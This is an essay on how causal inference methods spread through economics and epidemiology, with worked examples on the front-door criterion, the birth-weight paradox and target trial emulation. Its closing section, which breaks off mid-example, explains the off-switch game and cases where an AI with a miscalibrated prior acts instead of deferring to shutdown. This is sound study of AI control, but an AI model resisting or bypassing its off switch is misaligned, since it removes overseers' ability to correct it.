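P(Y | do(M=m)) = Σ P(A=a) P(Y | M=m, A=a)

Employment is 0.5 × 0.56 + 0.5 × 0.44 = 0.50 with a certificate and 0.5 × 0.36 + 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.30 without one. A certificate raises employment by 0.20.

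Since the course works only through the certificate, its effect is 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10. The other 0.12 comes from drive, which nobody has measured. Pearl calls this identification strategy the front-door criterion.

On a larger graph it can be hard to know which rule to apply next. Pearl compares the problem to integration in school calculus, where the rules make it easy to check an answer but don't show how to find one. In 2006 Shpitser and Pearl published an algorithm that returns a formula for the effect whenever one exists and otherwise reports failure. The do-calculus is also complete, meaning that if its rules cannot identify an effect, no other method can without stronger assumptions. Elias Bareinboim and Pearl later extended the approach to applying results from one population to another. The analyst marks on the graph where two places, such as Los Angeles and Hawaii, may differ, for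 example in age distribution, and an algorithm determines whether findings from one can answer a question about the other.

Computer scientists valued this because it turned identification into a computation that a machine can carry out on a graph of any size, and because even a failure is informative. But the algorithm is complete only for assumptions that a graph can express. For an economist with an instrument and a hidden confounder, it correctly classifies the average causal effect as not identifiable. Imbens and Angrist identified the average effect for compliers by adding monotonicity, an assumption the theorem does not cover.

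Computer scientists also favored graphs partly because they already knew them. In the 1980s Pearl developed Bayesian networks, graphs of conditional probabilities that computers use for tasks such as diagnosing a disease from its symptoms. He says he and his colleagues always drew arrows from causes to effects but didn't dare call the arrows causal. D-separation came from this work, so computer scientists had many of the tools before they used them to ask causal questions.

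They also ask some questions that economists rarely do, such as whether data on two variables can reveal which causes the other. In a linear model, this is possible if the error is independent of the cause and the distributions are not all normal. Imbens remarks that economists usually know the direction already. For example, they want to know how much education raises earnings, and nobody supposes that later earnings caused the schooling.

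### The missing examples

Besides his five reasons, Imbens complains that the literature on graphs has few worked empirical examples. He finds no substantive ones in Pearl's 2000 textbook or in *The Book of Why* (2018), by Pearl and Dana Mackenzie, and says the books' models can look like "a set of solutions in search of problems".

Imbens's main example is the front-door criterion. In the standard illustration, smoking causes lung cancer only through tar deposits, and a hidden gene affects both smoking and cancer. The statistician David Freedman objected that the gene might also affect tar deposits, that smoking might cause cancer in other ways, and that nobody can measure tar accurately in living people. Imbens adds that a hazardous workplace might cause both tar deposits and cancer. Pearl and Mackenzie say they do not dispute Freedman's criticism of this example and would defer to cancer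 specialists. If the people who promote a method will not defend its favourite application, Imbens doubts that many better ones exist.

He knew of no application in economics. The nearest candidate was Adam Glynn and Konstantin Kashin's 2018 study of a real job-training programme, with signing up as the treatment and actual enrolment as the mediator. They said that the assumptions would not hold for such programmes. The certificate example above has the same weakness, because driven people would probably be more likely to complete one.

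Pearl grants that there is "much truth" in the complaint but blames the economists. He argues that they produced no studies using graphs because they had heard repeatedly that graphs were confusing or deceptive. This is probably partly right, since a method without users will not accumulate examples. But economists' reluctance cannot explain why books by computer scientists also lacked examples.

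### A short list of accepted designs

Economists have built what Imbens calls a canon of identification strategies. It includes instrumental variables, regression discontinuity, difference-in-differences, synthetic control and adjustment for measured covariates. Difference-in-differences compares the change over time in a treated group with the change in an untreated one. Synthetic control combines untreated places to imitate the treated one.

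Economists' canon of research designs tends to preserve the notation that came with it. Students learn the designs as undergraduates and again as graduates, often from books such as Angrist and Pischke's *Mostly Harmless Econometrics* (2008), which contains no causal graphs. A researcher can write "difference-in-differences" and expect referees to know the assumptions and where they usually fail. Imbens says economists view strategies outside the canon with much more suspicion until enough people use them. A researcher who ran a front-door study would have to defend the method as well as the application, which a young economist has good reason to avoid.

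Software for these designs also differs from an identification algorithm because it gives economists an estimate and a standard error from a finite sample. The algorithm returns a formula that assumes we know the distribution of the data exactly. If the formula adjusts for twenty yes-or-no covariates, they have over a million possible combinations, and most datasets will contain no observations for nearly all of them. Pearl regards estimation as an ordinary statistical task that begins after the causal work is done. Imbens thinks that much of the difficulty is in estimation, and that it differs from design to design. For example, an instrument may barely affect the treatment, or the treated and untreated groups may have too few comparable people.

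An exchange on Twitter in 2019 shows how far apart the two sides were. Bareinboim asked how anyone could solve a problem with a hundred variables in the language of potential outcomes. The economist Jason Abaluck replied that nobody should draw conclusions from a hundred-variable graph, because no reader could check it. He said a researcher should find a design that reduces the problem to a familiar one. Pearl had in effect answered this in 2014, when he conceded that a problem with three variables does not need a graph but said that the researcher needs one to reduce a complicated situation to three variables.

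Both arguments seem sound, but they apply at different stages. If a lottery assigns the places, a graph adds almost nothing. If the instrument is a person's distance from the training centre, it may be valid only among people in similar districts. The researcher then has to choose what else to hold fixed, and the wrong choice can open a path through a collider. A graph would help with that choice, even though the design is a standard one.

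### Regression discontinuity as a test case

Regression discontinuity, which the psychologists Donald Thistlethwaite and Donald Campbell introduced in 1960, is Imbens's best evidence that economists accept methods from other fields. Suppose the employment agency gives a place on the course to everyone who scores below 50 on a test and to nobody else. People who score 49 and people who score 51 should be much alike, so a jump in the employment rate at 50 measures the effect of the course on people near the threshold. The main assumption is that applicants' average potential outcomes change smoothly with the score. This fails if applicants can arrange to score 49. In 2008 the economist Justin McCrary proposed a test for such manipulation, which checks whether unusually many people score just on one side of the threshold.

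A causal graph helps little with any of this, because its arrows do not show whether a relationship is smooth. Economists instead plot the outcome against the score, so that readers can see the jump.

Economists had barely heard of the design until a handful of studies caught their attention around 2000, and it is now standard in undergraduate courses. Imbens concludes that economists adopt methods when the examples are good enough, and he cites the equally quick spread of synthetic control and machine learning.

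The same history also supports Pearl, since economists did not take up a useful method from a neighbouring discipline for forty years. It is an imperfect test of whether they would adopt a new formalism, because they could describe regression discontinuity in the notation they already had. Machine learning is a better test because it came from computer science with its own vocabulary. Economists learned it anyway, so hostility to computer science cannot be the whole explanation.

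### Heckman and Pinto's third position

Heckman and Pinto (2023), in *Econometric Causality*, think that economists should not rely on either rival, because econometrics already had a causal theory. They trace it to Ragnar Frisch and his student Haavelmo. Frisch wrote in 1930 that causality is in how we think, not in the exterior world. In this tradition, a stable function gives the outcome from all its causes, and an effect is the result of a thought experiment that changes one cause and holds the others fixed. Defining an effect is separate from identifying or estimating it, and Heckman and Pinto criticise Holland for mixing these tasks by allowing only experimental manipulations to define an effect.

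The simplest example is the equation Y = βT + U, where T is the treatment and U stands for all other causes. If T and U are independent, an ordinary regression recovers β. If they have a common cause, or if U affects T, β is still the effect of T, but the regression generally gives the wrong value for it. If T affects U, β is only the direct effect, and the regression mixes it with the effect that passes through U. The equation is the same in every case, so an economist has to specify the rest of the model before interpreting the regression.

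Heckman and Pinto say that Rubin's approach has no ready way to handle unobserved variables or restrictions from economic theory, and that it ignores simultaneous equations. The last criticism conflicts with Imbens, who counts supply and demand, a system of simultaneous equations, among the strengths of potential outcomes. They object to the do-calculus because it cannot use assumptions about functional form. Their example is the generalised Roy model, named after a 1951 paper on choosing between occupations. Under this model, people would enrol in the training course if they expected the gain in earnings to exceed the cost, and they would decide partly on the basis of factors the researcher cannot observe. The do-calculus cannot identify the course's effect because these factors influence both enrolment and earnings. Econometricians can make progress by assuming that an observed cost, such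 as travel, and the unobserved factors enter the decision as separate terms.

Heckman and Pinto describe the newer frameworks as "private languages" that reinvent parts of econometrics without citing it. Pearl makes a similar accusation against Heckman. He says that Heckman adopted the do-operator under the name "fixing" but rejected d-separation. As a result, he says, an earlier paper by Heckman and Pinto needed pages of derivations for a four-variable problem that takes two lines with a graph. If so, keeping the older language made some derivations longer. But the Roy model shows that the older language also had content that Pearl's graphs lacked, so economists didn't keep it simply out of habit.

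### What the text counts measure

Several researchers have measured the spread of causal methods in economics, though not of the notations. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Tracking the Credibility Revolution across Fields*, searched about 44,000 papers for keywords that name empirical methods. The sample consists of 31,500 working papers of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) from 1982 to 2025 and 12,300 articles from eleven leading economics and finance journals from 2011 to 2024. The table gives the shares that mentioned an experimental or quasi-experimental method in 2024:

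| Field | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Applied microeconomics | 63% |
| Finance | 47% |
| Macroeconomics and other fields | 39% |

Finance and macroeconomics now use causal inference methods about as much as applied microeconomics did in 2008–2010. Difference-in-differences accounts for most of the growth, while instrumental variables, regression discontinuity and experiments have spread much less. Established methods can also become less common, and an earlier version, Goldsmith-Pinkham (2024), found that the use of synthetic control had declined since 2020.

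These figures don't show whether Pearl or Imbens is right. A paper that mentions instrumental variables may use structural equations, potential outcomes or a graph, and a paper counts even if it mentions a design only to criticise it. Both men would expect the shares to be high. The lag between fields is more informative. Economists in finance and applied microeconomics share a discipline and could read each other's papers without learning a new formalism, so a common notation evidently does not guarantee that methods spread quickly. Goldsmith-Pinkham also finds a wide gap between the methods applied economists use and those in the *Journal of Econometrics*, where nonparametric estimation and asymptotic theory dominate.

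*Causal Claims in Economics* (2025) used a language model to extract claims from over 44,000 working papers. The share of claims that rest on causal inference methods rose from roughly 4% in 1990 to nearly 28% in 2020. The language model also built a graph of economic concepts from each paper's claims, so these graphs do not show how many economists draw their own.

Anecdotal evidence suggests that causal graphs are entering econometrics. The first 2025 issue of The Econometrics Journal, titled *Philip G. Wright, Directed Acyclic Graphs, and Instrumental Variables*, includes a paper by Paul Hünermund and Bareinboim on causal inference and data fusion. It also includes a study of butter and flaxseed duties by the economist Philip Wright, Sewall Wright's father. Pearl credits Philip Wright with inventing instrumental variables in 1928.

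## What changed practice in epidemiology

Pearl blamed culture for economists avoiding graphs while epidemiologists took them up. Supporters of the new methods in epidemiology say instead that epidemiologists adopted them because they solved problems the field already had. *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* (Daniel, De Stavola and Vansteelandt, 2017), a reply to critics, cites several such successes, including an explanation of an old puzzle about birth weight, better estimates when confounders change over time, and a reanalysis of hormone therapy data that removed most of a conflict with a large trial. Epidemiologists have since turned the same ideas into a standard procedure and compared its results with those of randomised trials.

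### The birth-weight paradox

Babies whose mothers smoke weigh less on average than other babies and are more likely to die. Yet among babies of low birth weight, those of smokers are less likely to die. The biostatistician Jacob Yerushalmy reported this in 1971. As Downey recounts in *Causation, Collision, and Confusion*, Yerushalmy thought the findings "raise doubts and argue against the proposition" that smoking interferes with a fetus's development. According to *Methodological Challenges in International Comparisons of Perinatal Mortality*, the pattern reverses above about 3,000 grams, where the babies of smokers do worse. Later researchers found the same reversal when they compared twins with single babies, and babies whose mothers had high blood pressure with other babies.

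In 2006 Sonia Hernández-Díaz, Enrique Schisterman and Miguel Hernán explained the paradox with a causal graph, using records of 3 million babies. Smoking lowers birth weight, but so do other things, such as birth defects, and some of these are far more dangerous than smoking. Birth weight is therefore a collider:

smoking → birth weight ← birth defect → death

Smoking can also have its own arrow to death. Suppose that smokers and non-smokers have 10,000 babies each, and that 200 babies in each group have a defect that always makes them small. Another 1,000 of the smokers' babies and 400 of the non-smokers' babies are small without having the defect. Smoking raises the risk of death from 20% to 21% for babies with the defect, and from 0.5% to 1% for all others. The low-weight babies then look like this:

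| Mother | Low-weight babies | With the defect | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoker | 1,200 | 200 | 42 + 10 = 52 | 4.3% |
| Non-smoker | 600 | 200 | 40 + 2 = 42 | 7.0% |

Smoking raises every baby's risk in this example, but smokers' low-weight babies die less often than non-smokers' because only a sixth of them have the defect, compared with a third of the non-smokers'. No babies of normal weight have the defect, and 1% of the smokers' babies in that group die, compared with 0.5% of the non-smokers'. The example therefore also reproduces the reversal at higher weights.

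This makes the explanation possible, but someone still has to find a hidden cause that is common and dangerous enough. Nancy Krieger and George Davey Smith preferred to explain the paradox by random damage to the sperm, egg or embryo. Daniel and colleagues replied that such damage is another hidden cause of both low weight and death, so the graph already covers it. *Towards a unified perinatal theory* (2019) makes the stronger objection that the curves cross in many comparisons, while the proposed hidden causes either apply to only one of them or are as vague as "genotype".

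That paper favours changing the denominator from births to fetuses still in the womb. Suppose that 100,000 women with high blood pressure and 100,000 without it are still pregnant at 30 weeks. In the following week, 1,000 of the first group and 200 of the second give birth, and 50 and 20 of these babies die. Per birth, the babies of women with high blood pressure do better (5% die, against 10%). Per fetus in the womb at 30 weeks, they do worse (50 deaths per 100,000, against 20). On this view, a comparison among births is useful for telling parents how their baby is likely to do, and the paradox comes from treating that comparison as if it measured a cause.

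Loh and Ananth (2025), in *Does Adjusting for Causal Intermediate Confounders Resolve the Perinatal Crossover Paradox?*, tested the collider explanation on a related case, using 203,990 births at American hospitals. When they separated out the effect of pre-eclampsia (a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy) through preterm birth, the condition seemed to protect babies (risk ratio 0.60). Adjusting for three conditions that might be the missing common causes (early separation of the placenta, poor growth and infection of the membranes) did not remove the apparent protection. A hidden cause could still explain it, but would need a strong effect on mortality. Loh and Ananth call the paradox unresolved.

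An epidemiologist can avoid Yerushalmy's mistake without settling this. Smoking affects birth weight, so the first condition of the backdoor criterion rules out adjusting for birth weight when the question is whether smoking kills babies.

### Confounders that earlier treatment changes

In the early years of the HIV epidemic, doctors tended to prescribe the drug zidovudine to patients whose CD4 count, a measure of immune cells in the blood, had fallen. A low count also predicts death, so it confounds the comparison of treated and untreated patients. But the drug also affects later counts. Robins had faced the same problem with the smelter workers, whose illness could both result from their exposure and end it.

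A small example shows why ordinary adjustment fails. Suppose 1,000 of 2,000 patients start the drug at a first visit, regardless of their health. At a second visit, 40% of those who started have a low count, compared with 80% of those who did not. Doctors now give the drug to 90% of patients with a low count and 10% of the rest. Without the drug at the second visit, the risk of death is 0.5 with a low count and 0.2 with a high one, and the drug reduces either risk by 0.1. The first treatment affects death only through the count.

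If everyone took the drug both times, the risk of death would be 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.22. If no one ever took it, the risk would be 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.44. The drug halves mortality. An analyst who compares the patients who took it both times with those who never did has these data:

| Drug at both visits | Second CD4 count | Patients | Deaths | Weight | Weighted patients | Weighted deaths |
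|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Low | 360 | 144 | 1/0.9 | 400 | 160 |
| Yes | High | 60 | 6 | 1/0.1 | 600 | 60 |
| No | Low | 80 | 40 | 1/0.1 | 800 | 400 |
| No | High | 180 | 36 | 1/0.9 | 200 | 40 |

The crude death rates are 150/420 = 0.36 with the drug and 76/260 = 0.29 without it, so the drug looks harmful. Comparing patients with the same CD4 count gives a reduction of 0.10, which has the right sign but is less than half of the true 0.22. The missing 0.12 is the benefit of preventing low counts, which the analyst removes by holding the count fixed. If some hidden aspect of health affected both the count and survival, the count would also be a collider, and adjusting for it would add further bias.

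The last three columns show the solution, which is to weight each patient by one over the probability, given their count, of the treatment they got at the second visit. Only 10% of patients with a high count got the drug, so each of the 60 in the second row represents ten people. In the weighted data, treatment no longer depends on the count, and the death rates are the correct 220/1,000 and 440/1,000. The g-formula gives the same answer but requires a model of how the count develops, whereas weighting requires a model of how doctors prescribe. The drawback of weighting is that a few unusual patients can dominate the result.

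Hernán, Brumback and Robins (2000), in *Marginal structural models to estimate the causal effect of zidovudine*, applied this method to HIV-positive men in the Multicenter AIDS Cohort Study. A marginal structural model describes how average potential outcomes depend on a history of treatment, and they estimated theirs with weights of this kind. They reported three ratios of the death rate with zidovudine to the death rate without it:

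| Analysis | Mortality rate ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Crude | 3.6 | 3.0–4.3 |
| Adjusted for CD4 count and other covariates at the start | 2.3 | 1.9–2.8 |
| Marginal structural model | 0.7 | 0.6–1.0 |

Zidovudine, which had seemed to more than double mortality, now seemed to reduce it by 30%. Readers had reason to believe the new figure because a placebo-controlled trial in the 1980s had found that the drug prolonged the lives of people with AIDS.

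The second analysis used only covariates from the start of the study, so the fall from 2.3 to 0.7 combines the effect of using later CD4 counts at all with the effect of using them correctly. The three figures therefore don't show how wrong an ordinary adjustment for later counts would have been. The last figure also depends on having measured everything that influenced both prescribing and survival. Sterne, in *Estimating the causal effect of HAART in the Swiss HIV cohort study*, says HIV cohorts measured these factors excellently. Few other areas of medicine have a single blood test that guides treatment and predicts death so well.

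### Hormone therapy and the start of follow-up

Observational studies once suggested that women who took hormones after menopause had 40–50% less coronary heart disease. Then the Women's Health Initiative, a trial with over 16,000 women, compared oestrogen plus progestin with a placebo and found more heart disease among the women taking hormones. Many epidemiologists blamed the discrepancy on unmeasured confounding. For example, women who chose hormones might have been healthier to begin with.

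In *Observational Studies Analyzed Like Randomized Experiments*, Hernán, Alonso and colleagues (2008) looked for the fault in the design of the earlier Nurses' Health Study analysis, which had compared current users of hormones with non-users. If hormones cause heart attacks soon after women start taking them, some of the most vulnerable women will already have had one and will be missing from the group of healthy current users. Epidemiologists call this depletion of susceptibles. A trial avoids it by following women from the day they are assigned to treatment. Hernán and colleagues therefore divided the nurses' data into a sequence of "trials". In each one, they took the women who were eligible at that point and compared those who then started hormones, whether or not they later stopped, with those who did not start.

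In the reanalysis by Hernán and colleagues, the hazard ratio, which compares the rates of heart disease in the two groups, was 1.42 for the first two years (95% confidence interval 0.92–2.20) and 0.96 for the whole follow-up (0.78–1.18), so the apparent protection had disappeared. Later writers often say that the reanalysis found the same increase in risk as the trial. That fits only the estimate for the first two years, and even that estimate's confidence interval includes no effect. Hernán and colleagues attributed most of the remaining difference from the trial to how long the women were followed and how long ago they had reached menopause. The hazard ratio was 0.84 for women within ten years of menopause and 1.12 for the others.

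To imitate the trial, the researchers had discarded years of follow-up and many of the women, and ignored what they knew about who stopped taking hormones. Daniel and colleagues stress that the analysis was a demonstration and say it would be "madness" to advocate doing this in general. The exercise mattered because it drew on the same women and had the same hidden confounders as the earlier analysis, so the change in the result must come from a different choice of whom to compare and from when.

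### Target trial emulation

Hernán and Robins later developed this approach into target trial emulation, which means designing an observational study by first writing the protocol of the randomised trial it is meant to imitate. Hansford, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies*, describe two steps: specify the trial, using only variables that the data contain, and then match each part of the protocol to the data. One of their examples is surgery for lung cancer in elderly people. A protocol for it might look like this:

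| Component | Target trial | Emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Elderly people with a new diagnosis of lung cancer | The same, judged from records up to the diagnosis |
| Treatment strategies | Surgery within six months, or no surgery | The same |
| Assignment | Random | Assumed to be as good as random among patients with the same recorded age, stage and health |
| Follow-up | Starts at assignment | Starts at diagnosis |
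| Outcome | Death | Death in the records |
| Causal contrast | Risk of death if everyone followed one strategy or the other | The same |
| Analysis | Compare the two groups, allowing for departures from the strategies | Copy, censor and weight the patients, as explained below |

Analysts can fill in this table without learning any notation, yet it includes all the familiar assumptions. Ignorability is in the assignment row. In the strategies row, the analyst must define the treatment, which guards against vague treatments that undermine the consistency assumption.

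The most important feature is "time zero". In a trial, researchers check that a patient is eligible, assign a treatment and start follow-up at almost the same moment. In a database, the analyst has to choose all three times afterwards and can easily choose badly.

Suppose doctors schedule a useless operation for 500 of 1,000 patients, to take place six months after diagnosis. In each half, 100 patients die in the first six months and another 100 in the next six, so 40% die within a year with or without the operation. An analyst who groups patients by whether they had the operation will count 400 in the surgery group, because 100 died waiting. Of those 400, 100 die, or 25%. The other group now has 600 people, including the 100 who died waiting, and 300 of them die, or 50%, so the useless operation appears to halve mortality. Epidemiologists call the six months before surgery immortal time,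 because nobody who counts as a surgical patient could have died in it.

The remedy is to copy, or clone, every patient at diagnosis and put one copy in each group:

1. All 1,000 patients enter both the surgery group and the no-surgery group. The 200 early deaths count in both, because at the time of death each patient's record was still compatible with either strategy.
2. At six months, the analyst stops following (censors) each copy whose patient has departed from its strategy. The surgery group loses the 400 survivors who had no operation, and the no-surgery group loses the 400 who had one.
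3. The 400 copies left in each group receive a weight of two, so that they also represent the copies that have gone. Their 100 deaths count as 200.

Each group now has 400 deaths among 1,000 people, which is the right answer. With real patients, the weights in the third step must depend on health, as in the HIV analysis, because doctors do not choose patients for surgery at random.

The error can be just as large in real data. Hansford and colleagues cite a study in which Kuehne and colleagues analysed a chemotherapy for ovarian cancer in several ways. An analysis that included immortal time gave a hazard ratio of 0.56, a large apparent benefit. Emulating a trial gave 1.12 (confidence interval 0.96–1.28), which was compatible with the actual trial's result. Such mistakes are common. *Improving reporting of observational studies of interventions* (Hansford, McAuley and Cashin, 2025) cites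 a review of 200 observational drug studies from 2022, in which 70% had at least one bias caused by their design. Emulation does not remove confounding by unrecorded variables, as its supporters acknowledge.

### How well emulations match trials

When a trial already exists, researchers can emulate it and compare the two results. In the largest single project of this kind, RCT-DUPLICATE, researchers used three databases of insurance claims to emulate 32 drug trials. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, then collected 106 such pairs from 49 studies, including most of those from RCT-DUPLICATE. The correlations between the emulated and actual effects were:

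| | All pairs | Closer emulations |
|---|---|---|
| RCT-DUPLICATE | 0.82 (32 pairs) | 0.93 (16 pairs) |
| Wang, Tang and colleagues | 0.58 (106 pairs) | 0.83 (62 pairs) |

The 2026 review counted an emulation as close if the records captured the outcome and the comparison treatment well and the trial had no features that routine care cannot reproduce. For instance, some trials make patients stop their existing medicine on the day of randomisation, which doctors seldom require in routine care.

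A correlation measures only whether emulations find large effects where trials do, so it would be perfect even if every emulation exaggerated the effect in the same proportion. Wang, Tang and colleagues therefore also divided each emulated ratio by the trial's ratio. The average was 0.97 (0.92–1.03), so the emulated ratios were not generally higher or lower than the trials'. But in 43 of the 106 pairs, the two ratios differed by 20% or more. That spread matters more than the average to a doctor who has one emulation of one drug. For some outcomes, the emulations also tended to differ from the trials in one direction. Their ratios were about 24% lower for blood clots in the veins and 20% higher for respiratory outcomes.

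Some failures had obvious causes. Two of the studies used records of American veterans, 98.8% of them men, to imitate trials in which 66% of participants were men. In another, the data ended after 25 days, although the trial had counted deaths up to day 30. But the final regression model, which included delayed drug effects, treatment that began in hospital and differences in the share of men, explained only about a tenth of the variation in agreement, so most of the reasons for disagreement are still unknown.

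Vart (2026), in *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?*, interprets such results more harshly. In the half of RCT-DUPLICATE where close emulation was impossible, the correlation between emulation and trial results was 0.53, and the two agreed on statistical significance only 50% of the time, which Vart compares to flipping a coin. This seems too severe, because two flawless trials of the same modest effect will often disagree on significance. Chance can put one result just above the threshold and the other just below it. Agreement on significance therefore understates how close two estimates are.

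The benchmarks also have more serious limits. Every emulation in the 2026 review was done after its trial had been published, so the analysts could have known the answer they were supposed to get. Only 17 of the 49 studies had a publicly registered protocol. Wang, Tang and colleagues mention an earlier comparison by Hemkens and colleagues of observational studies published before the corresponding trials. Those studies considerably overstated the benefits, though they were not explicit emulations.

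The benchmarks also cover an unusual set of questions, those with a real trial to compare against. When Wang, Tang and colleagues read the full texts of candidate studies, they excluded 446 for emulating a hypothetical trial or not naming a real one. People mostly use the method when there is no trial to check the results against, and nobody knows whether it works as well in those cases.

The correlations also don't show how much emulation improves on older methods. A review by Anglemyer and colleagues had already found that well-conducted observational studies differed little from trials on average (a ratio of 1.08, with an interval of 0.96–1.22). To measure what emulation adds, researchers have to analyse the same data with and without it, as Kuehne and colleagues did for ovarian cancer. Several comparisons of this kind are striking, but people may have published them for that reason.

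### A reporting standard and a dispute about a name

The UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence and the European Medicines Agency both endorse the target trial framework. But in a 2023 review of 200 studies that emulated a trial, only 58% fully described the protocol. An international group therefore published the TARGET guideline in 2025, a 21-item checklist for such studies. Authors must report the target trial and how they matched each part of it to the data.

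*Raising the bar for causal inference* (Lumbard, 2025) announced that *PLOS Medicine* would make the TARGET checklist compulsory for such studies after a six-month transition, which ended in April 2026. Lumbard emphasises that TARGET is a reporting standard and leaves authors free to choose their methods. An author can therefore complete the checklist perfectly for a badly confounded study, but readers would at least find time zero and the assumptions about confounding stated, and could object to them.

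Vart accepts that the framework has removed avoidable errors but wants to call it target trial "approximation". An emulation has no random assignment, and databases often lack what doctors consider, such as frailty. Even basic facts can be unreliable. In one hospital's records, smoking status was unknown for 36% of patients and changed in implausible ways for 55%. An emulation also has no blinding. In one study, people who started statins were 46% more likely to be diagnosed with dementia, and Vart suggests that they may simply have seen doctors more often about their memory. Supporters of the framework mention most of these limits, but Vart argues that the caveats are lost when clinical guidelines and summaries for patients use the word "emulation". This is plausible, but Vart offers no evidence that readers trust an "emulation" more than an "approximation", which would be easy to test.

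### How deep the use of graphs goes

Epidemiologists use causal graphs more than economists do, but often superficially. *Use of directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) to identify confounders* (Tennant, Murray and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 234 health research articles from 1999 to 2017 that reported using one. Only 62% made a graph available, 21% stated which causal effect they wanted to estimate, and none reported checking the graph against the data. The typical graph had 12 variables and 29 of the 66 possible arrows. Each of the 37 missing arrows is a claim that one variable has no direct effect on another. Only eight articles cited evidence for any of the arrows they drew.

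*Construction and Application of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Leading Medical Journals* (Deng and Du, 2026) examined 72 graphs from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *The Lancet*, *JAMA* and *The BMJ*. In 39 cases (54%), researchers adjusted for a different set of variables than their own graph implied. They left out confounders in 19 cases and added variables that the graph did not call for in 23, so a few did both. Researchers reported drawing only 26 of the graphs at the design stage. They may have drawn the rest afterwards, to illustrate a choice they had already made.

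Some of these mismatches are not misuse. In 15 of the 19 cases with missing confounders, the researchers lacked the data, and a graph that shows an unmeasurable confounder gives the reader a useful warning. Adding a variable that affects only the outcome can also be harmless. Deng and Du did not examine whether the mismatches changed any results. It may be more telling that only three of the 72 graphs contained a collider. Colliders are the main thing that graphs help people notice and intuition misses, as the birth-weight paradox and M-bias illustrate, so researchers who draw only confounders are using the graph as a list.

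Both reviews also started from articles that mentioned graphs, so they can't show how common graphs are. *Covariate selection strategies and estimands* (Reinhammar and Waernbaum, 2025) started instead from articles on risk factors that used regression, published in 2020 and 2021 in leading medical journals and their sister titles. Of the 58 that tried to explain a disease rather than predict it, three presented a causal structure as a diagram. Many of the others let the data choose the covariates, such as by keeping those with a significant association with the outcome, which doesn't prevent adjusting for a collider. The review's search terms favour traditional studies, so the true share of articles with graphs is probably higher. Still, most of these researchers seem to have worked much as they would have before 1995.

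### What could have caused the change

No study isolates what made epidemiologists adopt any of these methods. Seeing a paradox explained and some wrong estimates corrected may have persuaded them, though the dates fit this explanation only loosely. The HIV paper appeared in 2000, the birth-weight paper in 2006 and the hormone paper in 2008, but 172 of the 234 articles that Tennant and colleagues found date from 2015 or later. By then epidemiologists also had textbooks, courses and free software such as DAGitty, which works out from a graph which variables to adjust for. Any of these could have mattered as much as the early successes.

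The influence of these successes is also hard to separate from that of the people behind them. Hernán was an author of all three papers, and Robins of two. They used graphs for one problem and potential outcomes for another, and taught both at Harvard. Epidemiologists might have adopted these methods through the group's teaching even without the famous examples.

In each case, epidemiologists had independent reasons to accept the new answer. They already believed that smoking harms babies, and trials had tested zidovudine and hormone therapy. This probably made the examples convincing, but it also means people remember the analyses that came out right. Daniel and colleagues accuse their critics of citing "cherry-picked" successes of informal reasoning and ignoring its failures. The same objection applies to a history of formal methods that consists of these three papers.

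Target trial emulation probably spread partly because doctors and regulators already knew how to read a trial protocol and had no new notation to learn. But large databases of health records became available in the same years, and regulators wanted to use them, so demand for a method like this was growing anyway. Researchers could learn a little more from the rule at *PLOS Medicine*. A difference-in-differences study could estimate its effect on reporting by comparing emulations there before and after April 2026 with those in journals that have no such rule. To learn whether studies also became more accurate, researchers would need emulations with protocols registered before the corresponding trial results came out.

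## The formalisms of AI alignment and the questions they answer

Epidemiologists mostly adopted methods for answering questions they already had, and they could sometimes check the answers against a trial. AI alignment has several formalisms, including assistance games, causal influence diagrams, theories of agents embedded in their world, and singular learning theory. Each addresses its own question, and researchers have few similar outside checks on the answers.

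### Assistance games and the off switch

An assistance game has two players, a human and an AI, who receive the same reward. Only the human knows what the reward depends on, so the AI has to infer it from what the human does. The question is how the two should behave to make the reward as high as possible.

The best-known result is about switching an AI off. An AI with almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, since it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) asks whether uncertainty about what the human wants would change this. In the game, the AI moves first and has three options. It can act at once, which amounts to disabling the switch; propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the AI off; or switch itself off, which is worth 0.

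Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and only the human knows which. Then

acting at once = 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

waiting for a human who judges correctly = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting is worth 4 more because the human stops the action when it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the AI gives some probability to both the action being good and the action being bad.

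Real people make mistakes. If the human misjudges the action with probability e, whether it is good or bad, then

waiting = 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

The advantage over acting is 4 − 10e, so waiting pays while e is below 0.4. At e = 0.5 the human's verdict is a coin toss, and waiting is worth 1, half as much as acting. (The original paper uses a different model of error, in which people err more often when little is at stake.)

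The same calculation works for any probability p that the action is good. Acting is worth 20p − 10 and waiting is worth 10p − 10e. If p is at least one half, waiting is better when e is below 1 − p, that is, when the human is wrong less often than the AI would be if it acted. An AI that is 90% sure the action is good should wait only for a human who errs less than 10% of the time. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a different model, where an AI facing a human who is not fully rational keeps its off switch only if it is uncertain.

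But the AI has to use its own estimate of p. Suppose its designers have given it an estimate of 0.9 when the truth is 0.6, and the human errs 20% of the time. It will value acting at 8 and waiting at 7, so it will act. The true values are 2 and 4, so it should have waited. The off switch then fails to correct a mistaken AI, which is its main purpose. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) lists inaccurate priors and irrational humans as two known reasons such an AI can come to ignore instructions.

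The original game also assumes that the human knows everything the AI knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In one of their examples, a user wants an AI to delete some files. The user knows which version of the operating system is running, and the AI knows which version its code was written for. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

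| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

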